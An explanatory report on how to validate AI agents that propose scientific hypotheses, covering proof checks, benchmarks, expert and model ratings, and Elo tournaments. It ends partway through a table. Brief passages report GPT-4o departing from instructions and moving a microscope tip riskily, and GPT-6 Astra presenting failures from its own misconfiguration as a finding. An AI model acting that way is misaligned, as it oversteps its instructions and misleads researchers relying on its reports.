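# Validating AI Agents Whose Scientific Hypotheses Have Not Been Tested by Experiment

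## What counts as checking a hypothesis, and where AI agents stop

A hypothesis is a claim about the world that implies some observation and could turn out false. Scientists check one by working out what they should see if it is true, and then looking. Software built on large language models now proposes hypotheses in biology, chemistry, materials science and other fields faster than laboratories can test them. Instead of laboratory tests, developers mostly judge these systems by scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with known answers), expert ratings, or evaluations by a second model. Validating such a system means finding out how credible its untested hypotheses are, which depends on what kind of check each has passed.

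### How a scientific agent works

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on a huge body of text to predict what comes next. After further training on human feedback and on problems with known answers, it can summarise papers, write code and answer questions. On its own, it only returns text. A scientific agent is a system, built on such a model, that chooses its own research steps, such as searching papers, running code or proposing experiments. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) uses "scaffolding" to mean the ordinary software around the model that gives it memory and access to tools.

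Most agents have similar parts. A retrieval component searches papers and databases and gives the model the relevant passages. A code component runs programs the model writes, for instance to analyse a dataset, and returns the output. Memory carries findings from one step to the next. A critic, usually a language model with different instructions, looks for flaws in each proposal and often ranks the proposals. Co-Scientist, Google DeepMind's agent for generating hypotheses, runs many such components in parallel to propose, criticise, rank and revise them. A few agents also control laboratory hardware.

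### The research cycle and the open loop

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes automated science as a cycle of forming a hypothesis, deducing a prediction from it, running an experiment, and revising the hypothesis based on the result. For example, a hypothesis might be that an existing drug slows liver scarring. If so, human liver cells treated with the drug should deposit less collagen, the main protein in scar tissue, than untreated cells. A laboratory grows both sets of cells and measures the collagen. If it finds no difference, the researcher may drop the hypothesis, try a higher dose, or suspect that the drug acts on another type of cell. The robot scientists Adam and Eve ran such cycles in yeast genetics and drug screening years before the first language-model agents.

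Most language-model agents stop after making a prediction. In an open loop, the agent proposes hypotheses but receives no experimental results, so its later proposals rest on the same literature as its first. In a closed loop, the agent receives the results of new experiments and uses them to revise its hypotheses and choose what to test next.

Developers use "closed loop" loosely. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 working systems and found nine that feed results into their next step. Seven of the nine rely on an internal signal, such as a benchmark score or an automated review. The developers of an eighth say it has a closed loop but have released nothing that shows how the loop works. Only CAMEO, a materials-science platform from 2020 with no language model, used physical measurements to select the next experiment. ChatBattery came close,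 but its laboratory synthesis confirmed a final candidate and did not steer the search.

The count is rough, because a second coder, working from abstracts alone, agreed with the first on the level of autonomy for only five of ten sampled systems. The survey also centres on software research up to June 2026. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar judgment about biomedicine. Laboratories have confirmed findings from several agents, but the full loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis "is still often anecdotal".

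### Ordering the checks by strength

Ding and colleagues rank checks by soundness and resistance to gaming. A check is sound if passing it guarantees that the claim is true, and it resists gaming if an agent cannot pass it without being right. Their ladder has eight rungs, with proof-checking software at the top and a model's opinion of its own work at the bottom. The order below adapts theirs to hypotheses in natural science, using the liver drug as the example.

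| Check | What a pass establishes | For the liver drug |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The statement follows from the axioms | Not available |
| Executable test | Code or an equation gives the right output on the inputs tried | The agent's analysis script recovers known values from a trial dataset |
| New physical measurement | The predicted effect appeared in this system, under these conditions | Treated cells lay down less collagen than untreated cells |
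| Existing data | Earlier records fit the hypothesis | Patients who took the drug for another illness developed less scarring |
| Simulation | The effect follows from the simulator's rules and data | The drug binds its target protein in a computer model |
| Expert judgment | Specialists find the claim plausible | Liver specialists rate the proposal highly |
| The model's own opinion | A language model finds the claim plausible | The agent's critic ranks the proposal near the top |

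The middle of this order differs from the original by Ding and colleagues, which puts instruments and simulators on one rung and places held-out data (data the developers kept back from the system) beside executable tests. A claim about a drug needs finer distinctions. A measurement on living cells can contradict everything the researchers assumed, whereas a simulator can return only what its rules and training data imply, so an error in the rules goes undetected. Some simulators are neural networks that attach a confidence score to each output, but that score reflects how often the network was right on similar cases, so it is little help with a case unlike any of them. Existing data come from nature, but they were collected for another purpose, often without the comparison group the hypothesis needs, and the agent may already have read about the outcome.

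An executable test ranks above a physical measurement because checks are ranked by how independent and automatic they are. A test suite gives the same result every time, while noise or a contaminated sample can spoil a measurement. However, executable tests can check only claims about code and numbers. An equation can predict every held-out value and still describe the wrong mechanism. No executable test can check whether the drug slows scarring, so the new measurement is the strongest check available for that claim.

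Expert judgement ranks lower. Experts can draw on unpublished laboratory experience, but a fluent argument can mislead them. A model's opinion ranks lower still. Language models used as judges favour longer answers and their own output, and Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, found only weak agreement between automated judges and the 6,749 scientists who rated AI-generated ideas. Ding and colleagues also include source-checking in their ranking, which confirms that a cited paper exists and supports the sentence that cites it. This is worth doing, but an agent can cite every paper correctly and still draw a false conclusion.

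One proposal usually contains several claims, and some may be much better checked than others. An agent might argue that a drug blocks a certain enzyme, that the enzyme drives scarring, and that patients will therefore improve. Biochemists may have measured the blocking directly, while only the model's reasoning supports the claim that patients will improve. Ding and colleagues see a recurring failure in which the best-checked claim makes the others seem credible too. An evaluator has to determine separately which check each claim has passed.

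### Why natural science has no proof checker

In mathematics, the soundest check also takes little compute. An agent writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel verifies that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. A persuasive style doesn't help a false step pass, though the kernel cannot detect whether the formal statement captures what the mathematician meant. Apart from that limitation, an agent can generate proofs in bulk and keep those that pass. Zitnik and colleagues report that agents that generate and score many candidates in this way have made progress on mathematical problems that had been unsolved for decades.

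A proof can be checked without an experiment because the axioms and the proof together contain everything that decides whether the theorem follows. Whether a drug slows scarring depends on how cells behave, which reading alone can't establish. Someone has to grow the cells, and faster software doesn't make them grow faster. Even then, the answer is incomplete, because measurements vary from one dish to the next, a wrong dose can hide a real effect, and an effect in isolated cells may not occur in a patient. Automated laboratories help in some fields, but they remain expensive and limited in the kinds of work they can do. In Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026), James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, explains that they handle mostly chemistry and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

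In some sciences, such as astronomy and cosmology, researchers cannot run the experiment, so they test a hypothesis with new observations. An astronomer works out from the hypothesis what a telescope should record, then points the telescope. The hypothesis has to come first so that its author cannot fit it to the result. Ding and colleagues describe agents that trigger follow-up observations across a network of telescopes. These observations show whether the agent was right that there was something to see, but its interpretation of a spectrum usually goes unchecked. In cosmology, *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) envisages agents that generate many candidate models, evaluate them against data and propose new experiments to distinguish between the promising ones. Much of that work relies on existing data, and only the proposed experiments would provide the stronger check against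 new data.

### The backlog of untested hypotheses

The clearest evidence that new hypotheses are appearing faster than scientists can test them comes from *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech that surveyed 637 working scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom. According to the study's chart, which Gamble (2026) reproduces in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, 41% of scientists had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. A group of 44%, which may overlap with the first, said that their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection.

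Scientists spend part of the time AI saves them checking its output. Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) reports that scientists with a net time saving said they saved an average of just under seven hours a week. Codreanu told Hall that 46% of the scientists who save time spend more than a quarter of it on checking, which is at least about an hour and three-quarters a week for someone with the average saving. Codreanu also said that 89% spend more than a tenth of it on checking, while Gamble gives 88%. Checking can mean reading code in computer science, or running a laboratory experiment in the life sciences, which reported the highest share of saved time spent on it.

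The figures are scientists' own estimates, and the researchers recruited participants through online panels, which may have drawn in too many frequent users of AI. The questions covered AI in general, so the figures do not isolate the effect of agents. The study also did not assess the quality of the hypotheses in the backlog. Codreanu told Gamble that many seem worth considering, but that is his impression. More laboratory capacity would make sense if the hypotheses are strong, but better filtering would do more good if most are weak.

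*Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), supports the idea that AI supplies some of these proposals. It analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. Those exploring research directions often asked the model to propose what to investigate. When scientists asked for help carrying out research, they came back to clarify, check or revise the output about a third of the time. The messages cannot show what they checked elsewhere, at the bench or in the literature.

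### 400 proposals and room for 40 tests

Suppose an agent has searched the literature on existing drugs and proposed 400 drug-disease pairs, each a claim that a certain drug would help against a disease for which doctors do not now prescribe it. The laboratory has the staff, cells and money for only 40 tests, so someone has to choose among the pairs. At half an hour per proposal, a specialist would need 200 hours, or five working weeks, just to read them. Gary Peltz at Stanford had far fewer candidates when he used Co-Scientist to look for drugs against liver fibrosis, the scarring in the example above. Google DeepMind reports that the agent picked three drugs and Peltz two, few enough to test them all on human liver cells.

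The choice of which 40 pairs to test has a large effect on what the laboratory finds. Suppose that 20 of the 400 pairs would pass the laboratory test, though nobody knows the number in advance. Forty pairs drawn at random would include two of the 20 on average, and about one draw in nine would include none. A perfect ranking would place all 20 among the 40. The evaluator has only proxy scores, which stand in for a laboratory test, such as an expert's rating, a model's judgment or the result of a simulation. A proxy score is useful here to the extent that it raises the number of passing pairs among the 40 from two towards 20.

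The choice of which 40 proposals to test also makes the agent harder to judge. Its hit rate, the share of tested hypotheses that the laboratory confirms, would be about 5% with random choice and 50% with perfect ranking, even though the agent's 400 proposals are the same in both cases. How much the 40 results reveal about the 360 untested pairs depends on how the laboratory chose the 40.

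## What benchmark answers show and what a discovery requires

Before anyone picks 40 of the 400 drug-disease pairs, the evaluator needs to establish what the developers claim about the agent. "It can do science" is too vague to test. The developers may mean that the agent knows the field, analyses data correctly, predicts outcomes, chooses informative experiments, or produces findings that are true and new. These five claims need different evidence.

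| Claim about the agent | Evidence it needs | Example with the drug-disease pairs |
|---|---|---|
| It knows the field | Correct answers to unseen questions from the field where it will work | It names the proteins a drug acts on and the side effects doctors have recorded |
| It analyses data correctly | Correct results, over repeated runs, on raw datasets whose answer someone has established independently | From patient records, it recovers a difference in scarring that statisticians have already confirmed |
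| It predicts outcomes | Accurate predictions of measured results it could not have seen, compared with those of a simple rule | It predicts which drugs reduced collagen in an unpublished screen |
| It chooses informative experiments | A comparison with other ways of choosing, given the same number of experiments | Its predictions improve more after 20 tests it chose than after 20 random ones |
| It produces true and new findings | New laboratory tests of its hypotheses and of a comparison arm (hypotheses from another source, tested in the same way), plus a search for earlier reports | More of its pairs pass than of an equal number that specialists chose, and nobody had reported them before |

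An agent can meet one of these standards and fail the others. If 20 of the 400 pairs would pass the laboratory test, an agent that predicted failure for every pair would be right 95% of the time without finding a single treatment. An agent with poor judgement could also propose one true and new pair by luck, so one success is not enough to show good judgement. Zhu and Cai (2026) similarly warn in their review of agents, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, that one completed run is evidence that a system can do a task, but not of how often it will.

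Zhu and Cai also argue that a result applies to a whole configuration, S = (M, H, E, U), where M is the model, H the software around it, E the environment it acts in, and U the person or institution that gives it a goal and permission to act. If a developer changes the search tool or the critic, the earlier score is for a different system. An evaluator should therefore ask for results from the agent the laboratory will use, since a score for the language model inside it is weaker evidence.

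### What a question benchmark measures

Many of the scores that developers publish come from question benchmarks. Experts write questions with known answers, and software or a second model compares the model's responses with the answer key. This is a reasonable test of whether an agent knows the field, but it differs from research in several ways. A correct response adds nothing to what scientists know. The experts have also chosen the question and made sure it has an answer, whereas a researcher may spend months on a question that turns out to have none. Grading is also immediate, unlike laboratory testing.

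Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, shows how fast such scores can rise. The paper that introduced it, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025), reported a best score of 8% on the full set. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2%. The two scores are not exactly comparable, because the organisers had removed questions that leading models of the time could answer, which kept the first scores low, and Fable 5.2 had tools. Even so, in under two years models went from failing nearly all the questions to answering most of them, without having to find out anything that the question writers did not already know.

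Benchmark scores can also rise faster than usefulness. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), from Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, gives several reasons. Benchmark designers often set the difficulty by what earlier models could do instead of what people can do, and they favour tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train models specifically to do well on a benchmark.

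Sometimes a high score doesn't reflect the skill a benchmark is named for. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Asadi and colleagues in which models reached top scores on questions about chest X-rays without receiving the X-rays. The models could probably guess the answers from the wording of the questions. The paper also cites Thais and colleagues, who found contradictory results on two benchmarks with similar methods, CORE-Bench Hard and ReplicationBench. At least one of them must be measuring something other than the intended skill.

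Once most models score well on a benchmark, it no longer separates good agents from better ones, and experts have to write a new one. *AutoSciBench* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) automates the writing of new benchmarks for computational biology, materials science and clinical imaging. One agent writes a question, prepares the data files and works out the answer. Other agents attempt the task several times. A judge then checks whether the task has a clear answer and how often the agents found it, and the first agent revises any task that is unclear or too easy. In computational biology, average accuracy on the new tasks was 22.4 percentage points lower than on benchmarks written by people, and in materials science it was 25.5 points lower. Some drop was inevitable, since the procedure revises tasks until agents struggle with them. But the drop was large enough that an evaluator can learn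 little from an accuracy figure without knowing how the questions were chosen.

AutoSciBench tests data analysis, which is closer to research than recalling facts is. Kim and colleagues point out that faulty software often produces an error message, while an incorrect analysis of scientific data may produce a plausible number and no warning. Their tasks are meant to make the agent go back to the raw measurements and combine several pieces of evidence, but each task has an answer that its author worked out in advance.

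An agent can be as accurate on new hypotheses as on a benchmark and still have a low hit rate. Suppose a benchmark contains equal numbers of effective and ineffective drug-disease pairs, and the agent labels 90% of each kind correctly. It then labels the 400 new pairs with the same accuracy. It marks as effective 18 of the 20 that would pass the laboratory test, but also 38 of the 380 that would fail. The laboratory receives 56 recommendations, and about 32% of them pass. The hit rate is low because effective pairs are much rarer among the new proposals than in the benchmark.

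### Whether high scores carry over to real work

An atomic force microscope maps a surface by moving a very fine tip across it on a flexible arm, the cantilever, and recording how the arm bends. Using one well takes practice because the operator must adjust the settings, capture a clean image and interpret it. *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy* (Mandal, Soni and colleagues, 2025) describes AILA, a system that connects language models to a real microscope. Its planner passes each request to one of two agents, one that writes code to operate the microscope and another that analyses the images.

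The team also built AFMBench, a set of 100 tasks for the physical microscope, of which 69 need more than one tool and 17 need both agents. They tried four language models, with three attempts at each task, and counted a task as a success only if all three attempts worked. GPT-4o did best, at 65%, while GPT-3.5 succeeded at about a third of the tasks. GPT-4o's success rate varied widely by kind of task. It was 88.3% on tasks that needed only the instrument's documentation, 56.7% on calculations, 33.3% on image analyses, and 23.3% on tasks that combined documentation with image analysis.

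Claude 3.5 Sonnet had beaten the other models on earlier question benchmarks in materials science, so it would have been the obvious choice. On AFMBench, it scored 85.3% on documentation tasks, nearly matching GPT-4o, but did notably worse on the rest. Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025) report in *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents*, the preprint of the same study, that more than half of Claude's errors came from handing a job to the wrong agent. The researchers got similar results when they connected Claude through a different framework, which suggests that the weakness was in the model rather than in AILA's design.

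The researchers also found that GPT-4o departed from its instructions in 5.7% of attempts, a behaviour they call "sleepwalking". In one case they asked it only to change the cantilever, but it also moved the tip in potentially risky ways. A question benchmark would not have revealed this, because the model doesn't control any equipment in such a test.

All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so their success rates are weak evidence of what current agents can do with a microscope. The reversal in ranking is more useful as evidence that knowing a field and operating its equipment are separate skills, although it comes from one instrument and a few models. AFMBench does not measure whether an agent can think of a hypothesis worth testing, since the researchers set every task.

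The gap between exam scores and practical skill can close, though it may take years. Ai2's *Evaluating agents for scientific discovery* (2026) describes ScienceWorld, a text-based virtual world in which an agent carries out school experiments, such as finding the boiling point of an unknown substance with a thermometer and a stove. In 2022, models that earned an A on a multiple-choice science exam failed more than 90% of ScienceWorld, though the exam covered the same material. By early 2025, leading models scored in the low 80s on it.

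In a more recent comparison, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026) summarise the October 2026 round in *The Epoch Brief*. Researchers graded the output against the requirements they set for employees, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand over the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. Hong and colleagues explain that the models may have met the easier requirements, so this score doesn't mean that 65% of the work is done, and that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces of work if a person had submitted it.

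One failure in that round is especially relevant to scientific agents. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other language models and set their maximum output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. A biologist would make the same kind of error by leaving cells without nutrients during a drug test and reporting that the drug killed them.

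Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, but Fable averaged 82% on Epoch's tasks and Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason not to let an agent grade its own hypotheses.

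Part of the explanation may be that a single index number hides differences between models. The previous versions also had similar index scores, 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1, but Lee found that Astra led in mathematics and Fable in software (*GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Those two models also tied on Epoch's October tasks, so the index is not always misleading. Epoch's test is small, its staff graded the output by their own standards, and office research is fairly different from biology. Still, an evaluator choosing between the November models by index score would have had no reason to expect a 17-point difference.

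Another Epoch project comes closer to testing for discovery, because the agents had to produce a new method that worked rather than answer a question with a short answer. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to find a way to improve the training of language models. The agents could run experiments, and used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Owen and Bye compared the results with a technique from a recent paper that the models had never seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents' best attempt achieved 15% of the improvement that the human researchers had reported. This result could be unusually harsh, because the comparison used only one technique.

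### The argument that agents are not built for discovery

Bisht and colleagues think poor benchmarks are only part of the problem. They argue that current AI agents cannot carry out natural science on their own, and that bigger models and better tools will not change this without a different approach to training and deployment. They accept that agents are useful collaborators and don't dispute claims of autonomy in mathematics.

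Their first reason is that people still choose the problem. An agent searching for better battery materials can look for a solid that conducts ions well, but someone has to decide that conductivity matters more at this stage than whether a factory could make or recycle the material. Bisht and colleagues worry that AI draws researchers towards whatever is easy to measure. They cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers by Hao and colleagues, who found that scientists using AI published about three times as many papers, while the range of topics that scientists studied shrank by 4.63%. Those figures cover AI tools in general, so they are indirect evidence about agents.

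Their next reason is that the models never get to read much of what laboratories learn. Papers describe the procedure that worked, and leave out the supplier whose chemicals were unreliable or the step that only works if someone does it slowly. They also leave out most failures. Several groups may have tried a material and dropped it without publishing, and a model trained on published papers would have no sign of that. When Raccuglia and colleagues (2016) trained a machine-learning model on a laboratory's unpublished failed attempts to make crystals, it predicted the right conditions for new compounds better than experienced chemists did.

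A model trained on published work may learn to reject results that contradict that work. In 1982, Dan Shechtman saw a pattern in a metal alloy that the accepted rules of crystallography did not allow. Other scientists were hostile for years, but he was right and later won a Nobel Prize. Bisht and colleagues argue that a statistical model would probably have dismissed the pattern as an error. They add that training on human preferences pushes models towards familiar answers, and report that hypotheses from different companies' models closely resemble one another.

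Finally, they argue that most scientific benchmarks reward a single correct prediction and include no physical experiment. An agent can therefore score well without encountering a measurement that contradicts its prediction and having to decide whether the hypothesis, the simulation or the instrument was wrong. GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that predicts crystal structures, proposed 2.2 million of them, and researchers had independently made 736 by the time its developers published the work. Nobody had tried to make most of the others, so 0.03% is not a success rate. Bisht and colleagues rely more on a later review by Cheetham and Seshadri, who judged that the great majority of the proposals were not new, not practical to make or not useful.

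### How far the argument holds

Question benchmarks cost little, and a developer can rerun them on every new version of an agent to see whether a change made it worse, whereas a laboratory trial may take months and cover one disease. Benchmarks can also justify rejecting weak agents. If an agent cannot recover a known result from a patient dataset, its new claims based on similar data deserve little trust, and it would be wasteful to find this out in the laboratory. But this does not make a high score evidence of discovery. Some benchmarks aren't useful for rejection either. An agent for liver disease may do badly on questions about ancient languages without being any worse at studying liver disease.

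The other reply is that agents have already succeeded. Laboratory experiments have supported drug candidates from Co-Scientist and from Robin, an agent that proposed a treatment for an eye disease, dry age-related macular degeneration. These results are evidence against the view that language models can only repeat the literature. They are weaker evidence against the position of Bisht and colleagues, who call a system a co-scientist rather than autonomous as long as people do at least one of the main jobs, such as choosing the problem, running the experiments or interpreting the results. But that definition makes autonomy very demanding, since an agent that chose the disease, designed the test and interpreted the data would still not qualify if a technician had to handle the cells.

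Their case against larger models is also weaker than their case against extra software. They cite Ríos-García and colleagues, who found that the underlying model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in agents' success, and the software around it for only 1.5%. This supports their claim that adding another critic or memory component won't help much. It also suggests that a better model would help, as their opponents expect, although even a better model can't learn from failures that nobody recorded.

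Some of the gaps look easier to fix than the title of Bisht and colleagues' paper implies. A laboratory can give an agent its notebooks, including records of failed experiments, and can send measurements back to it, as CAMEO's developers did. Bisht and colleagues recommend publishing negative results, recording hypotheses before testing them and giving agents a lasting record of what they believe and how strongly. But feedback may not be enough. The agents in Owen and Bye's test could run experiments and see the results, and still fell far short of the human researchers.

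Whether the agent is autonomous matters little for the drug-disease pairs, because a pair is no less likely to be true if a person chose the disease. Unpublished failures matter much more, because other laboratories may have already tried and abandoned some of the 400 pairs. Benchmarks cannot help to find those pairs. A benchmark score measures the agent and is the same for all 400 pairs, so it may help the laboratory decide whether to use this agent, but not which pairs to test first.

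## Rating hypotheses before anyone tests them

A rating gives each of the 400 drug-disease pairs its own score, which a benchmark cannot do, and costs far less than a laboratory test. Developers usually get ratings from experts, a language model, or a tournament in which a model compares hypotheses two at a time. All these ratings are proxy scores, so their value depends on whether highly rated pairs pass the laboratory test more often than the others.

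### Blinded expert ratings

In a blinded rating, an evaluator puts every hypothesis into the same format, removes any sign of who or what wrote it, and mixes the agent's hypotheses with some from other sources. Several experts then score each hypothesis separately on a written scale. The scale has to define its numbers, because otherwise one expert's 5 may be another's 7. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) used a form on which an idea scores 5 for novelty if it makes only small changes to earlier work, and 8 if it differs in major ways from everything known. The evaluator averages the scores and reports how closely the experts agreed.

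Experts often disagree when they rate the same research. Two experts scored 50 AI-generated research proposals for *IdeaScientist* (2026), and their scores had a correlation of 0.56, where 1 means the scores rise and fall together exactly and 0 means one expert's scores don't help predict the other's. Three experts who scored 72 ideas for *InsightPro* (2026) had an average correlation of 0.57. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts who compared the same pair of research reports preferred the same one 58% of the time, while chance would give 50%.

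Ratings also depend on who is rating. The best evidence is the survey of 6,749 scientists mentioned earlier, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 121,640 preprints, mostly in biology and medicine, and used a language model to extract the scientific puzzle behind each one. They gave the puzzle and its context, without the authors' own hypotheses, to 26 models and asked for new hypotheses. Each participating author then rated five of these for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and their own willingness to pursue them. Removing careless responses left 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists.

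Authors were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, which they rated as more feasible and more likely to be true, though less novel. Their ratings of probability affected their willingness more than twice as much as their ratings of novelty. Highly cited scientists were less willing to pursue the hypotheses, though they rated them no lower on the other scales. All participants knew that AI had written the hypotheses, so the survey cannot separate their view of an idea from their view of its source. For the drug-disease pairs, these are reasons to hide the source from raters and to recruit them from several research groups, since a liver specialist may favour pairs that fit the pathway they already study.

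### A language model as judge

A model can rate all 400 pairs in an afternoon. The evaluator gives it the hypothesis and the same written scale that experts would use, and asks for its reasons and then a score. If the model compares two hypotheses, the evaluator runs the comparison twice with the order reversed, because many models favour either the first or the second position. The model also needs access to the literature. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, gave their agent's reviewing component ideas that scientists had already published. It rated their novelty at 6.14 out of 10 on average without a search tool and 2.38 with one.

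Studies disagree about how closely models' ratings match those of experts. Bao and colleagues compared three models' ratings with those of the scientists in their survey, and no model's correlation with the scientists exceeded 0.35 on any scale. The main problem was that the models scored nearly everything in the upper middle of the range, while the scientists gave weak ideas low scores. Telling the models to use extreme scores made little difference. Two of the models also rated the authors' own hypotheses, and both scored the AI-generated ones higher for novelty. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, gave the AI's hypotheses an average of 6.67 out of 9 and the authors' 4.36.

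Newer judges have done better in smaller studies. In *InsightPro*, GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated at 0.59 with the experts' scores, slightly above the experts' agreement with each other, while a much smaller model reached 0.43. The top three judges in *IdeaScientist* scored between 0.51 and 0.59. That comparison slightly favours the models, because it measured them against the average of two experts, which is less noisy than one expert's scores. In *The Alien Space of Science*, the judge matched individual experts 68% of the time, but on only ten pairs of reports.

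Stronger models probably explain part of the improvement. The raters also differed, since the scientists in the larger survey were judging ideas about their own papers, which they knew in detail. On soundness, even GPT-6 Astra agreed with the experts less than they agreed with each other. Soundness is probably more closely related than novelty or importance to whether a hypothesis would survive a test.

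Agreement between two models is weaker evidence, because models that learned from similar text can make the same mistakes. In *HypoKG* (2026), two models scored 13,200 biomedical hypotheses, and their scores had a correlation of 0.776, well above what experts usually reach with one another. Bao and colleagues warn that such agreement "may reflect shared priors instead of shared standards".

A developer can also train a judge on expert ratings. Bao and colleagues turned their survey into pairs of hypotheses in which the same scientist had preferred one to the other, and used these to train a reward model, which is a model that outputs a score instead of text. Training adjusts the scores s so that they predict the preferences through the Bradley–Terry formula:

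P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A))

If A scores one point higher than B, the formula gives a 73% chance that the scientist prefers A. On pairs the developers kept out of training, the biology version picked the scientist's choice 69% of the time for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. The best existing reward model scored between 49% and 55%. Reviewers at 46 conferences agreed with each other on 61% of comparisons, but they were judging different work, so this is only a rough benchmark. The trained judge predicts what scientists will say about a hypothesis, and will presumably copy their preference for familiar ideas.

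### Tournaments and Elo ratings

Comparing two hypotheses is often easier than giving each a number, but 400 pairs would need 79,800 comparisons for each to meet every other once. A tournament runs only some of these matches and estimates the ranking from the results. The usual method is the Elo rating, which Arpad Elo developed for chess players. Before a match, the ratings R_A and R_B give an expected score for A:

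E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

After the match, A's rating becomes

R_A + K(S_A − E_A)

where S_A is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, and K sets how far one match can move a rating.

Suppose a newly proposed pair rated 1,200 meets an established pair rated 1,400, and K is 32. The new pair's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^0.5), or 0.24. If the judge prefers the new pair, it gains 32 × 0.76, about 24 points, and rises to 1,224, while the established pair drops to 1,376. If the judge prefers the established pair, it gains about 8 points and the new pair loses the same number. An upset changes the ratings more because the result is further from the expected score. The method assumes that hypotheses have a consistent order, which fails if the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

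Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist builds its whole search around such a tournament. A scientist describes a goal, and a Supervisor divides the work among six agents. The Generation agent reads papers and writes hypotheses. The Reflection agent reviews them, first quickly and then with a literature search, and may break a hypothesis into assumptions and check each one. The Ranking agent runs the matches, and every new hypothesis starts with a rating of 1,200. The agent prioritizes matches between similar hypotheses, which the Proximity agent identifies, and matches that include new or highly rated ones. To pick a winner between leading hypotheses, the model simulates a scientific debate over several turns. It compares lower-ranked ones in a single turn.

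The Evolution agent then combines, simplifies or extends the top-ranked hypotheses. Its versions enter the tournament as new hypotheses alongside the originals, so a bad revision cannot replace a good hypothesis. Finally, the Meta-review agent summarises recurring criticisms and adds them to the other agents' instructions for the next round.

Gottweis and colleagues ran this process on 203 research goals. They divided each run's hypotheses into ten groups by when the system produced them, and found that the top ratings rose from the earliest group to the latest. They read this as evidence that quality improves with more computing time. But Gemini both wrote the hypotheses and judged the matches, so the rise shows only that later hypotheses did better in Gemini's judgments. The design makes this likely, because later hypotheses are often revisions of earlier winners, written from instructions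 that include Gemini's usual criticisms. A revision can win by answering an objection or adding detail without being any more likely to work on real cells. Gottweis and colleagues point out that the system does not directly optimise the Elo rating, but the feedback still pushes hypotheses towards features that win matches.

Elo ratings also have no fixed meaning outside their own tournament. Each match moves points from the loser to the winner, so the average stays at 1,200 whether the hypotheses are good or bad. If none of the 400 pairs could help a patient, the tournament would still produce a leader with a high rating.

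Gottweis and colleagues sought outside judgments of Co-Scientist's output. Four models, two from OpenAI and two from Google, ranked it above the output of other models on 15 goals, so the preference was not limited to one company's models. Experts who did not know which system had produced each answer ranked four systems on 11 of those goals, and Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36. The lead was small, since the average rank across four systems is 2.5 when there are no ties. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that evaluations of this size do not support reliable conclusions.

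They also measured how often the agent's reviews scored a correct answer above an incorrect one. Random scoring would give 0.5. With feedback from the Meta-review agent, the reviews reached 0.597 on a dataset the developers had built and 0.634 on a set of graduate-level science questions. These results come from Gemini 2.0, and newer models would probably do better, but they suggest that the tournament relied on judgments of modest accuracy. Laboratory tests have since supported some of the agent's drug candidates, but experts chose those from the top of the list, so the tests do not show that high-ranked candidates do better than low-ranked ones.

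### Whether ratings predict results

The most direct test of this comes from language-processing research, where carrying out an idea takes weeks of programming rather than lab work. In an earlier study, experts judged ideas from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, to be more novel than ideas from researchers. Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from both sources.

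Each researcher named the topics they preferred, and the organisers gave them a random idea on one of those topics without revealing its source. Nineteen received a human idea and 24 received one from the agent. They had three months, spent 103 hours on average, and handed in their code and a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the method. Another 58 experts, who also did not know the sources, wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects. Si and colleagues had preregistered the study, recording its design and hypotheses before seeing any results.

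| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Agent's ideas, before | Agent's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
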